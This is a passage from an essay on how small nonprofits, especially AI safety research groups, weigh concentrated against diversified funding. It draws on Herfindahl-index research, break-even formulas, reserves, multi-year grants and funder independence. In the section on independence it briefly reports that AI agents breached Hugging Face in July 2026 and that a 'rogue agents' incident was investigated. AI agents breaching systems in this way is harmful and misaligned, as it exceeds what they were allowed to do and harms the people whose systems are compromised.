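The simpler measure is the dependency quotient, from BoardSource's *Measuring Fundraising Effectiveness*, a guide for nonprofit boards. It is the total given by an organization's five largest donors divided by the organization's total spending, preferably over three years. If those donors gave $250,000 while the organization spent $1 million, the quotient is 25 percent, and losing all five would mean having to replace a quarter of the budget.

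The other measure is the Herfindahl index, which economists devised to describe how much a few firms dominate an industry. For a nonprofit, it is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of income. A group with one funder scores 1, and a group with ten funders that give equal amounts scores 0.1.

Take two versions of the group of ten, each of which raises and spends $1.8 million a year. One gets 80 percent of its income from a single funder and 5 percent from each of four others. The other gets a quarter from each of four funders. Their indexes are:

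0.80² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65

4 × 0.25² = 0.25

| | One funder at 80 percent | Four equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest funders' gifts as a share of spending | 100% | 100% |
| Largest funder's gifts as a share of spending | 80% | 25% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Number of equal funders with the same index | 1.5 | 4 |
| Yearly income left if the largest funder leaves | $360,000 | $1,350,000 |

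The dependency quotient doesn't distinguish the two groups, because neither has more than five funders. BoardSource allows any reasonable number of top donors, and a group this small should count only one or two. The index does distinguish them, but the last line is probably the most useful to a director. If work costs $150,000 a month, the first group's remaining income would pay for 2.4 months and the second's for nine.

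Both measures treat all money alike, which can make a group look safer than it is. Suppose the group gets $900,000 in general support, with $800,000 from one funder and $100,000 from a second, plus nine equal project grants totaling $900,000 from nine more funders. Its index is 0.23, which looks healthy. But general support pays for rent and for salaries between projects, and the index for that money alone is 0.80.

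### Kinds of revenue and numbers of funders

Revenue diversification means spreading income over more kinds of revenue, such as donations, fees and government grants. Funder diversification means spreading it over more funders. A research group funded by ten foundations has diversified its funders but not its kinds of revenue. A training center that sells courses and has one large government grant has more than one kind of revenue, but losing the grant could still close it.

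Researchers mostly study kinds of revenue because American tax returns report them. *The Adoption and Use of the Hirschman–Herfindahl Index in Nonprofit Research* (Chikoto, Ling and Neely, 2016) used unusually detailed returns that listed 13 kinds, including government grants, program fees, membership dues, interest and rent. But foundation grants and individuals' gifts both fall under "direct public support". If foundations paid for both versions of the group of ten, each version would have an index of 1, as if it had a single funder. Studies like this therefore can't detect any benefit of moving from the first version to the second.

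Chikoto and colleagues give an example of how merging sources hides differences. One organization gets $1, $49 and $50 from three sources, and another gets $25, $25 and $50. If a researcher merges the first two sources, both organizations have an index of 0.50. If the researcher counts all three separately, the first organization has an index of 0.49 and the second has 0.375. Merging ten foundations into one line loses far more information than merging two sources.

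The studies are therefore more useful to a director considering selling training or seeking government contracts than to one considering approaching another foundation. They still have some bearing on approaching a foundation, since a new kind of revenue usually brings a new payer with its own requirements.

### Whether varied revenue is steadier

The best-known study, Carroll and Stater's *Revenue Diversification in Nonprofit Organizations* (2009), found that nonprofits had steadier revenue when they relied more equally on earned income, investments and contributions. It measured how far each organization's revenue departed from its expected level. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Put at Least One Egg in Another Basket*, the study covered almost 300,000 American nonprofits from 1991 to 2003. Size affected the steadiness of revenue more than diversification did, and nonprofits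 that relied mainly on donations had less steady revenue. William Foster of Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits and donors, told the magazine that the first 5 or 10 percent of income from another source matters most.

Chikoto and colleagues used nearly the same measure of volatility on 103,701 nonprofits and found no significant relationship between diversification and volatility. This was true for all four ways they calculated diversification, from the three broad categories that Carroll and Stater had used to the full 13. The nonprofits in their data most like a research group were 25,175 that had several kinds of donated income and little other income. Diversification did not go with steadier revenue in that group either, and on the broadest measure it went with slightly less steady revenue.

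Volatility in their data averaged 2.1 percent, but this is a percentage of the logarithm of revenue, so the swings in dollars are much larger. For a group that expects $1.8 million, the logarithm is 14.4, and a deviation of 2.1 percent means taking in about 35 percent more than expected or 26 percent less. Other things equal, doubling an organization's spending was associated with about 9 percent lower volatility, and getting more than half of revenue from donations with about 12 percent higher volatility.

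Choi (2025), in *How Does Nonprofit Revenue Diversification Affect Revenue Volatility*, followed more than 10,000 nonprofits from 2004 to 2012 and compared each with itself over time. Before the 2008 recession, nonprofits had steadier revenue when they were more diversified. In one version of the analysis, diversification reduced volatility by 0.156 percentage points, against an average of about 1 percent. The effect disappeared from 2007 to 2009 and had not returned by 2012. Choi attributes this to different kinds of revenue moving together more in a crisis, so a nonprofit that loses one can't count on the others. Government grants and program fees helped steady revenue, while investment income made it less steady.

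If that is right, it matters which sources a nonprofit adds. *Nonprofit Revenue Strategy and Downside Risk* (2023) distinguishes between dividing revenue evenly among sources, whatever they are, and choosing sources that tend not to fall at the same time. In data from 2008 to 2012, which include the worst of the recession, the second strategy was associated with lower volatility and a lower risk of extreme losses. Extreme losses are closer than volatility to what a small research group fears.

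### What variety costs

*Diversification Reconsidered* (Frumkin and Keating, 2011) found that, in a large sample of American nonprofits, those with highly concentrated revenue spent less on administration and fundraising but had less stable finances. BoardSource expects a similar trade-off, because major gifts and foundation grants cost the least to raise but leave a nonprofit dependent on a few donors.

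New kinds of revenue also require new skills. A team that writes good grant proposals may know nothing about sales or about the monitoring and reporting that government contracts require. Adding a second foundation requires fewer new skills, so a group would probably save less by having fewer foundations than Frumkin and Keating's findings suggest.

Concentrated nonprofits may grow faster as well. Chikoto and Neely reached that conclusion in *Building Nonprofit Financial Capacity*, using American tax data from 1998 to 2003. The later study with Ling allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. It turns the Herfindahl index H into a diversification score:

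diversification = (1 − H) ÷ ((n − 1) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of kinds of revenue the researchers count. The score runs from 0, for a nonprofit with one kind of revenue, to 1, for one that gets equal amounts from every kind. With 13 kinds, a nonprofit that gets half its money from gifts and foundations and half from government grants has an H of 0.5 and a score of 0.54. Among nonprofits with mostly donated income, Chikoto and colleagues found that a score of 1 rather than 0 was associated with about 16 percentage points less revenue growth over five years. By that estimate, the nonprofit in the example would grow about 9 points less than one with a single kind of revenue.

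That is large compared with the 25 percent growth of the median nonprofit in the whole sample. But the estimate for the whole sample was half as large, and all the factors in that analysis together explained 3 percent of the differences in growth. Having only three or four categories had no significant effect on growth in the whole sample.

Evidence from Switzerland points to the same conclusion. Von Schnurbein and Fritz (2017), in *Benefits and Drivers of Nonprofit Revenue Concentration*, studied more than 200 fundraising charities and found that those with more concentrated revenue grew more between 2005 and 2012.

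In theory, a nonprofit that diversifies accepts a lower average income in return for a steadier one, like an investor who buys bonds as well as shares. Mayer and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility*, warn against assuming that nonprofits face this trade-off. A new source may bring in little money and also be unreliable.

### Why the studies disagree

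A 2019 meta-analysis by ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager pooled the results of earlier studies and found, on average, a small positive association between revenue diversification and financial health. Their summary for practitioners, *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health* in Nonprofit Quarterly, is more cautious. Diversification helped in some studies, did harm in others and made no difference in the rest, and they considered the arguments for and against it about even. The studies covered different kinds of nonprofits in different places, used different methods, and defined financial health in different ways, including revenue growth, volatility, assets, fundraising costs and survival.

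Some of the conflict comes from comparing different outcomes. A nonprofit can grow faster and have less steady income at the same time, so the Swiss result and Carroll and Stater's could both be right. Volatility is also a poor measure of danger, because an unexpected gain of $600,000 raises it as much as an unexpected loss of the same size, though only the loss would make the group of ten lay people off.

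Another problem is that organizations that close drop out of the data. Chikoto and colleagues needed revenue figures for both 1998 and 2003 to measure growth over five years, and they also deleted nearly 95,000 returns filed in special circumstances such as an organization's termination. The nonprofits in Choi's main fields have figures for more than eight of the nine years on average, so few of them can have closed early in that period.

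Leaving out nonprofits that closed can reverse a study's findings about growth. Suppose that 100 nonprofits with concentrated income and 100 with diversified income all start at the same size. Within five years, 20 of the concentrated ones close and the survivors grow by 30 percent, while five of the diversified ones close and the survivors grow by 15 percent. A researcher who looks only at survivors would conclude that concentration doubles growth. With the closures included, the concentrated nonprofits' combined income rises by 4 percent and the diversified ones' by 9 percent. Nobody knows whether the real closure rates differ that much, but a study that leaves out closures can't show whether diversification helps organizations survive.

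A nonprofit's finances can also affect how many sources of income it has. A well-managed nonprofit with money to spare can afford to develop a new source, which would make diversification look healthy, while one in trouble may try everything at once, which would make diversification look harmful. Growth can cause concentration rather than result from it. If one of four funders giving $450,000 each raises its grant to $2 million, the group's income grows by 86 percent and its concentration index rises from 0.25 to 0.41.

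Chikoto and colleagues avoided the last problem by measuring diversification in 1998, before the growth took place. They could not rule out that some nonprofits already had an enthusiastic main supporter in 1998, who then made them grow. *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* studied 11,335 American nonprofits from 2003 to 2020, using a statistical method meant to reduce reverse causation, and found that diversification made financial health worse. But research groups have very different income from emergency services, so the result may not apply to them.

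### What most small nonprofits do

For *How Small and Midsize US Nonprofits Get Their Funding* (2025), Kelley, Senbet and colleagues at Bridgespan took a random sample of 175 nonprofits of different sizes in civil rights, the environment and youth services. They sorted revenue into government money, program fees, foundation grants, individual donations and corporate grants. Tax returns don't separate foundation grants from individual donations, so they used audited accounts and annual reports to tell them apart.

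They found that 74 percent of the nonprofits got at least half of their revenue from one category. Another 11 percent had no dominant category, and the remaining 15 percent published too little to tell. Of those that could be classified, 87 percent relied mainly on one category. That category supplied about three-quarters of revenue on average, and where there was a clear second category, it supplied about 15 percent. Size made no difference, but field did. Youth services relied mainly on government and civil rights groups mainly on foundations, while environmental groups had no single pattern.

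Kelley and colleagues advise nonprofits to concentrate on one or two categories of income and get good at raising it. A nonprofit can follow this advice and still have many funders. Kelley and colleagues note that nonprofits that rely on foundation grants often work hard to attract many foundations, and a group that did so would count as concentrated in their data.

Their numbers show that a research group funded only by foundation grants is not unusual among nonprofits, and that plenty of nonprofits stay open this way. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't make it the best strategy. Many nonprofits may rely on one category because nobody else would pay for what they do. A civil rights group can't easily sell its work or get a government agency to pay for a campaign against the government. The sample also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show which groups later closed.

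Bridgespan's stronger argument is based on the largest nonprofits. *Nonprofit Organizations Achieve Significant Scale by Focusing on Concentration, Not Diversification* (2024) reports that over 90 percent of them raise most of their money from one category. But the small and midsize nonprofits in the 2025 sample are nearly as likely to do so, so relying on one category hardly distinguishes organizations that grew large from those that did not. The large ones do get a greater share of their revenue from their main category, about 90 percent compared with three-quarters. That could be a cause of growth or a result of it, as in the example of the funder that raises its grant to $2 million.

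The Bridgespan team also interviewed 15 leaders for *The Strengths Small and Midsize Nonprofits Build on* (Kelley, Senbet and colleagues, 2025). On average, the leaders estimated that they spent half their time on fundraising, more than twice the median for the research library directors. Fifteen people are too few to set a benchmark, and the interviews took place while federal cuts were making money harder to find.

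One of those leaders, Denise Raquel Dunning of Rise Up Together, a gender equity group, got almost all of the group's money from foundations and companies, and little of it was unrestricted. She recruited a council of eight to ten people willing to give, who gradually brought in others. Individuals now provide about 13 percent of revenue, including some larger unrestricted gifts. That is above the 5 or 10 percent that Foster thought mattered most, and it gives her more freedom in how she spends money. But if all other funding stopped, these gifts would pay for less than seven weeks of the year.

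### Why protection grows more slowly than the number of funders

How much safer an additional funder makes a nonprofit depends on how likely funders are to leave. Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási (2022), in *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, examined nearly a million grants to American universities and research institutions in the 2010s. Funders that gave to a recipient one year gave to it again the next year 69 percent of the time. After two years of giving in a row, the figure was over 80 percent, and after seven it was nearly 90 percent. The rise doesn't prove that relationships strengthen with age, because weak ones end early and the strong ones remain. A missed year also doesn't always mean that a funder has left, since some give every other year.

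Suppose, then, that each funder has a 20 percent chance of leaving in a given year. A group should expect to lose 20 percent of its income on average, whether it has one funder or twenty equal ones. Having more funders only makes the loss more predictable. A standard formula from portfolio theory gives the typical swing around that average, measured as a standard deviation:

swing = √(p × (1 − p) × (H + ρ × (1 − H)))

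p is the chance that a funder leaves, H is the Herfindahl index, and ρ is the correlation between departures, which is 0 if funders leave independently and 1 if they all leave together. The table uses a p of 20 percent, and its third column assumes departures are independent.

| Equal funders | Herfindahl index | Chance of losing half or more of income | Swing if departures are independent | Swing if the correlation is 0.3 |
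|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 40 points | 40 points |
| 2 | 0.50 | 36% | 28 points | 32 points |
| 4 | 0.25 | 18% | 20 points | 28 points |
| 10 | 0.10 | 3% | 13 points | 24 points |
| 20 | 0.05 | under 1% | 9 points | 23 points |

The first few funders help most. Going from one funder to two makes a loss of at least half the income more likely, because losing either funder is now enough to cause it. But the chance of losing everything falls from 20 percent to 4 percent.

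If funders' departures are correlated, adding more funders soon does little to reduce the swing in income. At an assumed correlation of 0.3, going from four funders to twenty reduces the swing from 28 points to 23, and no number of funders can bring it below 22.

Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for research funders, but there are reasons to think it is above zero. Shekhtman and colleagues found that two funders with one recipient in common were 135 times as likely to share another as a random pair of funders. In 2019, for example, 113 foundations gave to both Harvard and MIT, which was 40 percent of MIT's foundation funders. Funders that like the same organizations may also lose interest in them at the same time, though the grant data don't show whether they do. In AI safety, several funders also get their money from the same people. Suppose a group gets half of its income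 from Coefficient Giving, 30 percent from SFF and 20 percent from someone else. Its index by funder is 0.38. Dustin Moskovitz's share of SFF's 2026 main round was 46 percent. If he pays for that share of the group's SFF grant and all of its Coefficient grant, and one other donor pays for the rest of the SFF grant, the index by donor is 0.47.

Most groups' funders don't give equal amounts either. The next table adds the five funders of the group of ten one at a time, in the order the group won them.

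| Funder added | Gives | Herfindahl index | Income left if the first funder leaves | Share of the $1.8 million budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000,000 | 1.00 | none | 0% |
| Second | $500,000 | 0.56 | $500,000 | 28% |
| Third | $200,000 | 0.45 | $700,000 | 39% |
| Fourth | $80,000 | 0.41 | $780,000 | 43% |
| Fifth | $20,000 | 0.40 | $800,000 | 44% |

The second funder provides more protection than the next three together. The group would need 12 or 13 funders the size of the fourth to replace the first. It can't count on the remaining funders to give more, either. Shekhtman and colleagues found that the median change in a funder's giving was close to zero, even after seven years. A director can ask for an emergency increase, but later grants are usually about the size of the first.

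The newest funders are also the least dependable. On the same figures, a funder that has given once has about a 31 percent chance of not giving the next year, compared with about 10 percent for one that has given for seven years. A director who adds three new funders in case an old one stops giving may lose one of the new ones first.

Finally, a large funder can make others harder to win. *The crowding-out effect within government funding* (Zhao and Lu, 2019) is one of the few studies of several funders of the same kind, so it is more relevant to adding a tenth foundation than most research on kinds of revenue. It followed American international development nonprofits from 1995 to 2014. Those that got more from their main government funder got significantly less from other government funders, though the effect was weaker in larger organizations. Other agencies may have thought these nonprofits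 had enough money, or a small staff may have had no time left after serving its main funder. Foundations could behave differently, since some treat a respected funder's grant as a recommendation. But if the pattern holds for them too, a small group will find it hardest to add funders while its main one is generous, which is also when its director has the most time to look for them.

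## When another funder is worth the time

A new funder can bring a group money it would not otherwise have had and make the group less likely to close if its main funder leaves. These benefits are easier to weigh separately, so it helps to first consider a funder that brings no extra money.

Suppose the largest funder of the group of ten will pay for whatever part of the $1.8 million budget nobody else covers. If a new funder gives $100,000, the largest one gives $100,000 less, and the group's income stays the same. The group has gained only protection, so the new funder is worth the time if

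(p₀ − p₁) × L > h × w

Here p₀ is the chance that the group collapses in a given year without the new funder, and p₁ is the chance with it. L is the loss if the group collapses, h is the extra hours the new funder takes, and w is the value of an hour.

If the largest funder cuts its grant by less than $100,000, some of the new money is additional. The director then adds the net grant, counting only the additional money, and the new funder is worth the time if

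(p₀ − p₁) × L + net grant > 0

The net grant already allows for the cost of the hours, so the director should not subtract them again.

### One example with three answers

Suppose a collapse would cost $750,000. That is less than half the group's yearly budget, because its funders would spend their money on something else and its staff would find other work. The loss consists of abandoned research, months of job hunting and the team itself. At Green-Lowe's estimate of 80 hours per hire, recruiting ten people again would take 800 hours, or $120,000 at $150 an hour. The other $630,000 is a guess at the value of the unfinished work.

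The group is considering three new funders, each of which would take 120 hours of staff time a year. The table shows the result if the group's main funder is fairly secure, if that funder may well leave, and if that funder may well leave and the group also has to approach three funders for each one it wins.

| | Secure main funder | Shaky main funder | Shaky main funder, three approaches per success |
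|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of collapse | falls from 10% to 6% | falls from 25% to 10% | falls from 25% to 10% |
| Value of the lower risk | $30,000 | $112,500 | $112,500 |
| Hours | 360 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Cost at $150 an hour | $54,000 | $54,000 | $162,000 |
| Gain or loss | −$24,000 | +$58,500 | −$49,500 |
| Break-even value of an hour | $83 | $313 | $104 |
| Break-even loss from collapse | $1.35 million | $360,000 | $1.08 million |

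A director who values an hour at less than the break-even figure should look for the new funders. Habryka estimates that his own time is worth $337 an hour. That is above all three break-even figures, so someone whose time is that valuable should not look for new funders for protection alone.

The hours matter as much as the risk. If each funder took 66 hours, the figure used earlier for a typical foundation grant, three funders would cost $29,700 in staff time, and the group with a secure main funder would break even. If each failed approach ended after a one-hour first form like Astralis Foundation's, instead of taking 120 hours, the group that needs three approaches per success would spend 366 hours and come out $57,600 ahead.

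The fall in risk is the hardest number to estimate. It is the chance that the main funder leaves, multiplied by the chance that the new funders would then keep the group going. If losing the main funder is the only danger, a fall from 25 to 10 percent means the new funders would keep the group going 60 percent of the time. Three grants of $100,000 would pay for only two months of the group's work, or for fewer than two people for a year. To reach 60 percent, the new funders would have to give much more than $100,000 each, or the group would have to be willing to become very small.

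The example also counts only one year, though most of the work of winning a funder comes at the start. Suppose the group that spent 1,080 hours spends another 90 in the second year on keeping its new funders, but one leaves and the protection falls by a third. Over two years, the group gains $187,500 of protection for $175,500 of staff time, so the search is worth slightly more than it costs.

Even a little additional money can make another funder worth the time. If the three new funders give $300,000 in total, the group with a secure main funder breaks even when $24,000 of it, or 8 percent, is additional. The group that needs three approaches per success breaks even at about 17 percent. Some funders also cap the share of a group's budget they will provide. If the main funder will pay for only half, each new dollar from someone else allows it to give another dollar, and a group that wants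 to grow should count both.

### Staying small enough for several funders

Joey Savoie thinks diversifying funders is expensive but worth it for a group that doesn't try to grow as large as it can. He argued this during *Funding Strategy Week* (2024), an online event for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. At the time he ran Ambitious Impact (AIM), a London nonprofit that helps people start charities.

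He names two drawbacks, and the first is time. A donor who already pays for more than half of a group's budget is often its most sympathetic donor, who is usually the easiest to raise money from. Even two equally keen donors who always say yes take twice as much work as one. A commenter replied that double is a minimum, because some funders take ten times as long as others.

A larger budget can also reduce the number of willing funders. In Savoie's hypothetical example, four donors think AIM is worth funding at $2 million a year, but only two still think so at $4 million. A group that always takes the most money on offer will therefore tend to end up with one dominant funder.

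Savoie accepts both drawbacks because he doesn't think a group should take as much money as it can get. The most enthusiastic of several funders may have overestimated the group. Suppose four funders compare a group's next $1 million of spending with the best alternative, and judge it to be worth 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.5 times as much. The fourth would pay for it, but the average of the four judgments is 0.95, so the money would probably do slightly more good elsewhere. Requiring several funders to agree guards against this mistake.

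A commenter replied that this supports a less cautious rule than Savoie's, which is to stay well above every funder's standard. The commenter argued that if funders are about equally competent, a group could keep growing until most of them would refuse to fund further growth. Savoie answered that fundraising ability distorts funders' judgments. He thought a charismatic founder could raise about twice as much as an equally talented one without charisma, so he preferred a higher standard.

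Another commenter asked why a group couldn't refuse to grow past a certain size, however many funders it had. It could, and a director who already knows at what size to stop growing doesn't need four funders to find that out. Savoie's argument is strongest for groups that can't easily measure their own results, which includes most research groups.

His figures reflect budget size more than diversification. AIM used about 0.1 FTE a year to raise money for its own operations, and at a $2 million budget he found it easy to keep every donor to 25 percent or less. At $8 million, he expected one or two funders to provide over 80 percent and the fundraising to take about two FTE. At $150 an hour, the staff time costs $31,200 for the small budget, or 1.6 cents per dollar raised, and $624,000 for the large one, or 7.8 cents. The small budget takes a twentieth of the hours even though it has more funders,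 because far more funders are keen to give at that size.

The extra $6 million would therefore cost only about 10 cents per dollar to raise. Savoie turned it down because he thought the money would do more good elsewhere, not because of the cost of raising it. He expected AIM to achieve more with four times the budget, but far less than four times as much, and thought that $6 million could fully support five other organizations.

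AIM's accounts show how hard it is to keep to a 25 percent limit. Charity Entrepreneurship (2025), which is AIM's legal name, reported income of £4.33 million for the year to March 2025, of which £1.95 million, or 45 percent, came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Savoie may not have broken his own rule, because the accounts include restricted money and cover more than the operating budget he was describing. AIM's Herfindahl index was still about 0.22, roughly what a group with four or five equal funders would have. But several of the other large funders were intermediaries that pass on other people's gifts, so the index doesn't measure how many donors were behind the money.

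A group with many funders can still lose several of them if only one person knows them. According to the accounts, Savoie had been the main contact for AIM's major funders and planned to leave in December 2025, so AIM listed continuity of fundraising among its key risks. He handed the relationships over to other senior staff.

Budget size also matters for the smallest groups. The same reply that called double a minimum suggested that groups with budgets under $1 million might do better to know that other funders would give if necessary than to raise money from them now. For the earlier group of three, which raises $500,000, finding three new funders would still take 360 hours. But if the loss from a collapse shrinks with the staff, it is only $225,000, so cutting the risk from 25 to 10 percent is worth $33,750, well below the $54,000 it costs.

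If the group of three instead spends ten hours a year talking with each of three possible funders, that costs $4,500 and is worth it if it lowers the yearly risk of collapse by two percentage points. But an interested funder hasn't promised anything and may take five months to decide, so the group needs enough money to operate while it waits. Other groups that have lost the same main funder may also be asking for the same money.

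### Why every group can't diversify at once

About two years after FTX collapsed, Marcus Abramovitch argued that most groups in effective altruism could not diversify their funding. He estimated that Open Philanthropy had provided 89 percent of the movement's money in 2023. If groups get all their income from the funders he counted, Open Philanthropy's share of their budgets must also average 89 percent, weighted by budget size. Some small groups can be far below that because they hardly affect the average. Abramovitch thought diversifying would be harder for groups with budgets of $500,000 to $5 million, and basically impossible for larger ones.

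If his figures are right, Open Philanthropy's share is 89 percent, or $691 million out of about $778 million. He left out $318 million from GiveWell, which recommends charities and moves donors' money to them, because many of its donors are outside the movement. Including it lowers the share to 63 percent, though this may count some money twice. A commenter also showed that his $15 million for all individual donors was too low, since about $34 million a year went through one donation platform alone. Correcting that lowers the share only from 89 to 87 percent.

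AI safety now has more large funders. Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety money at just over 70 percent in 2025 and about 55 percent in 2026. Abramovitch's figure of 89 percent covers every cause, so comparing it with these shares doesn't show change over time. The 2026 figure is uncertain because Manifund cut its estimate of Longview's giving this year from $350 million in the summer to $200 million by November.

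What a particular group can do depends on which funders it can reach. The table uses the November figures.

| Funders a group can reach in 2026 | Coefficient's share of their money |
|---|---|
| All of them | 54% |
| All except the OpenAI Foundation | 62% |
| Coefficient and the six that take general applications from anyone | 88% |

Abramovitch's description fits a new group without contacts almost exactly. An established group that Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis already know has a much better chance of keeping Coefficient's share of its budget to half.

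If no AI safety group took more than half its money from Coefficient, Coefficient could give at most about $850 million of the $1 billion it plans to give in 2026. By Abramovitch's figures for 2023, Open Philanthropy could have given only $87 million of its $691 million under the same limit. If every group used Savoie's limit of 25 percent, Coefficient could give only about $284 million this year, so AIM can follow such a rule only because most other groups don't.

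Abramovitch considered how groups could depend less on one funder. They could charge for their services or look for new donors, which he thought worth pursuing but very difficult. A group that gets half its money from one funder could also do without that funder by halving its budget, but it would do less work. He recommended some of each, while mostly accepting dependence on one funder as better than shrinking. Each director still has to decide based on hours and risk, and spending 120 hours on another funder could be right for one group even if most groups in the field must depend on Coefficient.

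### Money from outside the field

Another argument for diversifying is that some donors would otherwise give their money to causes outside AI safety. If a group raises $100,000 from someone who would have given it to a university building, safety research gains the whole amount. Coefficient, by contrast, would probably give any $100,000 the group turned down to another AI safety group.

Suppose each dollar the group spends does a dollar's worth of good. Suppose also that a dollar from Coefficient would otherwise have done 90 cents' worth of good at another group, and a dollar from an outside donor would have done 20 cents' worth. A $100,000 grant then adds $10,000 of good if it comes from Coefficient and $80,000 if it comes from the outside donor. If staff time is worth $150 an hour, the group can justify up to 67 hours of fundraising for the Coefficient grant and up to 533 hours for the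 outside grant.

This also changes the result for replacement money. If the outside donor's $100,000 leads Coefficient to give the group $100,000 less, the group gains only protection. But Coefficient can spend that money on another group, which adds $70,000 of good, the difference between 90 cents and 20 cents on each dollar. The group's own results don't include this gain, so a director who looks only at them will spend too little time on outside donors.

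Savoie doubted that the difference is usually so large. American giving has stayed near 2 percent of the economy for years, so he thought fundraisers mostly move donations around rather than create new ones. A donor drawn to one effective charity may also have another good one in mind. He also thought it presumptuous to count a different cause that a donor prefers as nearly worthless. If the outside donor's money would otherwise have done 70 cents' worth of good per dollar, the grant would add only $30,000 and be worth at most 200 hours.

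One commenter replied that total giving may be stable while individual donors' giving is not, because many donors have never had a charity make much effort with them. Both could be right, since we can't tell from national totals how one donor would respond to a good conversation.

Outside donors can also pull a group away from its work. A commenter at a charity that helps people find jobs in animal advocacy measures success by how much each placement matters and whether it would have happened anyway. Outside funders don't use that measure, so staff have to collect and explain other measures. If the outside donor's $100,000 grant led the group of ten to spend 5 percent of its time on work only the donor wanted, that work would use up $90,000 of the group's budget, more than the $80,000 the grant was supposed to add.

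### A reserve or a longer grant instead

A group that worries about losing its main funder can also ask that funder for a reserve. Six months of spending would be $900,000 for the group of ten. If that gave the group enough time to replace the funder in half of cases, a 25 percent yearly risk of collapse would fall to 12.5 percent, a gain of $93,750.

The reserve looks very cheap to the director, who might spend 20 hours, or $3,000 of staff time, making the case for it. But it costs the funder more, because the money could have paid for work elsewhere. Suppose the funder thinks a dollar spent this year does 10 percent more good than one spent next year, and the reserve earns 4 percent interest. Holding $900,000 then costs 6 percent, or $54,000 a year, the same as the staff time for three new funders in the example. The reserve is still a good use of money for the group with a shaky main funder.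 If the risk of losing that funder were 10 percent, the reserve would provide only $37,500 of protection and would not be worth the cost.

Few groups can build such a reserve on their own. The group of ten would need ten years if it saved 5 percent of its income. Charity Entrepreneurship held £2.54 million in reserves in March 2025, enough for almost eight months at that year's spending. Its formal minimum was £233,289, the amount it would need to close down in an orderly way. But part of the reserves was set aside for particular purposes, and some came from fundraising rounds meant to cover more than one year.

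The great advantage of a reserve over new funders is that it still works if all the funders leave at once. Chen asked several people how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude and would have guessed higher. Ten percent over two years is about 5 percent a year. If such a crash made every AI safety donor stop giving, a group without a reserve would face at least that risk of collapse each year, however many of those donors it had.

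The donors are exposed to AI shares. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025, according to Pollard. Canelakes calculated that a broad estimate of the charitable commitments of Anthropic and its employees fell from $156 billion to $144 billion within days of the listing, only because the share price dropped. A reserve should therefore be in cash or government bonds, not in donated AI shares.

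*Proposal*, an essay on diversifying the money for important causes, suggests endowments as another way to get through funding shocks. An endowment funds work from its investment returns, so it has to be very large. The group of ten would need $45 million at a yearly payout of 4 percent. An endowment that size might make sense for a whole field, but hardly any funder would give so much to ten people.

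A multi-year grant is more realistic. *Funding Strategy Week* also included a proposal by Engin Arıkan to spread funding across years instead of across funders. He worried that one-year grants push groups to grow too early. In his invented example, a group that needs $100,000 a year could ask for $300,000 over three years, but it asks for $200,000 for one year because a bigger annual budget feels safer. It then has to hire people to justify the request, and a year later it needs even more. One reader who worked with new charities had not seen this and had more often seen the opposite pressure.

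The protection a longer grant gives depends on why funders leave. Suppose a funder who decides every year has a 10 percent chance of refusing each time, and so a 27 percent chance of refusing at least once in three years. If refusals mostly result from temporary bad luck, such as a tight budget or a skeptical new reviewer, deciding once every three years lowers the chance to 10 percent. That reduction is worth about $128,000 when a collapse costs $750,000, and the longer grant also saves two renewals. But if refusals come from lasting changes of mind, the chance of refusal at the next decision is still 27 percent, because the funder has had three years to change its mind. The longer grant then only postpones the loss, though the director at least knows when the money will end.

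Funders have reason to keep grants short, since someone who commits $300,000 to one group for three years can't give the last $200,000 to a better group that appears next year. But short grants have a less visible drawback, because people with children or mortgages may not accept a job that could end in twelve months. Both problems matter most for new groups, because funders know the least about them and they have the least to offer candidates.

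### Independence from a funder

A main funder can change what a group does even while its funding continues. If one foundation provides 80 percent of the budget, the director may drop a paper that would embarrass the foundation, even if nobody there would have complained. The decision rule leaves out this influence because it counts only collapses.

A director can still work out how much independence would have to be worth to justify adding funders. The group with a secure main funder lost $24,000 a year on its three new funders, so they would be worth having if the director valued the extra freedom at at least that much, which is 1.3 percent of the budget. For the group that needed three approaches per success, the figure is $49,500, or just under 3 percent. Many research directors would pay that to be able to publish what they like.

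A director is free to disagree with the largest funder only if the group could survive without it, so a fifth funder that gives $20,000 hardly helps. A year of runway may help more. Extra donors who give through the same grantmaker don't help much. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the money Coefficient Giving directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, but the same staff still decide who gets it.

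Independence matters most to groups that judge AI companies. In July 2026, AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to analyze the breach. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that philanthropy should pay for such work because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves.

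TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that much of the new money will come from shares in the companies these groups examine. An evaluator that added 20 Anthropic employees as donors would lower its Herfindahl index and depend less on Coefficient. But it would also have a reason to hope that Anthropic's shares did well, so readers could reasonably doubt its reports on Claude.

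TNW adds that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for checking AI companies just when the case for checking them grew stronger. One of the people Chen consulted suggested instead that safety funding might be worth much less after a crash. That would be true if the crash came because AI had stopped improving. But if shares fell after a serious accident, the checks would be more valuable, and an evaluator would need money from people who didn't own the shares.

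Such donors can do more for a small group than for a large one. Coefficient gave Redwood as much as about 66 grants of SFF's average size. A $100,000 gift from someone with no stake in AI would cover a fifth of the three-person group's budget.

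## Ways to reduce the time each funder takes

Funders determine much of the time an application takes, and they could easily cut some of it. Shortening the application form helps most. A group that wins one in four applications saves four hours per grant for each hour cut from the form, but only one for each hour cut from the report. For a renewal that succeeds 80 percent of the time, the two cuts save nearly the same amount of time.

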